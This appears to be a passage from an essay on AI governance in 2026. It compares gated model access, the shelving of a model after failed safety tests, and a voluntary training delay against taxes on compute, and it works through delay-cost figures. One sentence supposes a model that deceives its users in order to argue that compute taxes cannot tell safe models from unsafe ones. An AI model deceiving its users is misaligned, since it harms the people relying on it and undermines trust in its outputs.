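Companies also limited access to AI in 2026 without relying on price. In November, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

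Under an approval scheme, the provider checks who the buyer is and what they will use the model for, so a rich criminal gains no advantage over a poor hospital. The provider also has fewer accounts to watch. However, someone could still steal an approved organisation's credentials, and the provider can misjudge whom to admit. The scheme can also shut out small research groups that have a good use for the model but can't easily prove it, though a surcharge would shut out some of the same groups because they couldn't afford it.

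A developer can also decide to hold back a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that the model had fallen short in the company's safety tests. A tax on compute or tokens could not have separated this model from a safer one, because a model that deceives its users costs as much to run as an honest one of the same size. The decision kept this model off the market but did not stop the series for long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

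Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

By the earlier delay formula, a tax on training compute would have to be about 53% to delay a given training run by six weeks, if efficiency improves tenfold and the developer's training budget grows fourfold each year. With a fixed budget, the tax would have to be about 30%. Anthropic chose the same delay without having to pay anyone, though it lost some time to competitors.

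In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and its rivals have not promised to wait. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time, while a company trying to escape a tax or a legal cap would have to change the law, move abroad or break the rules.
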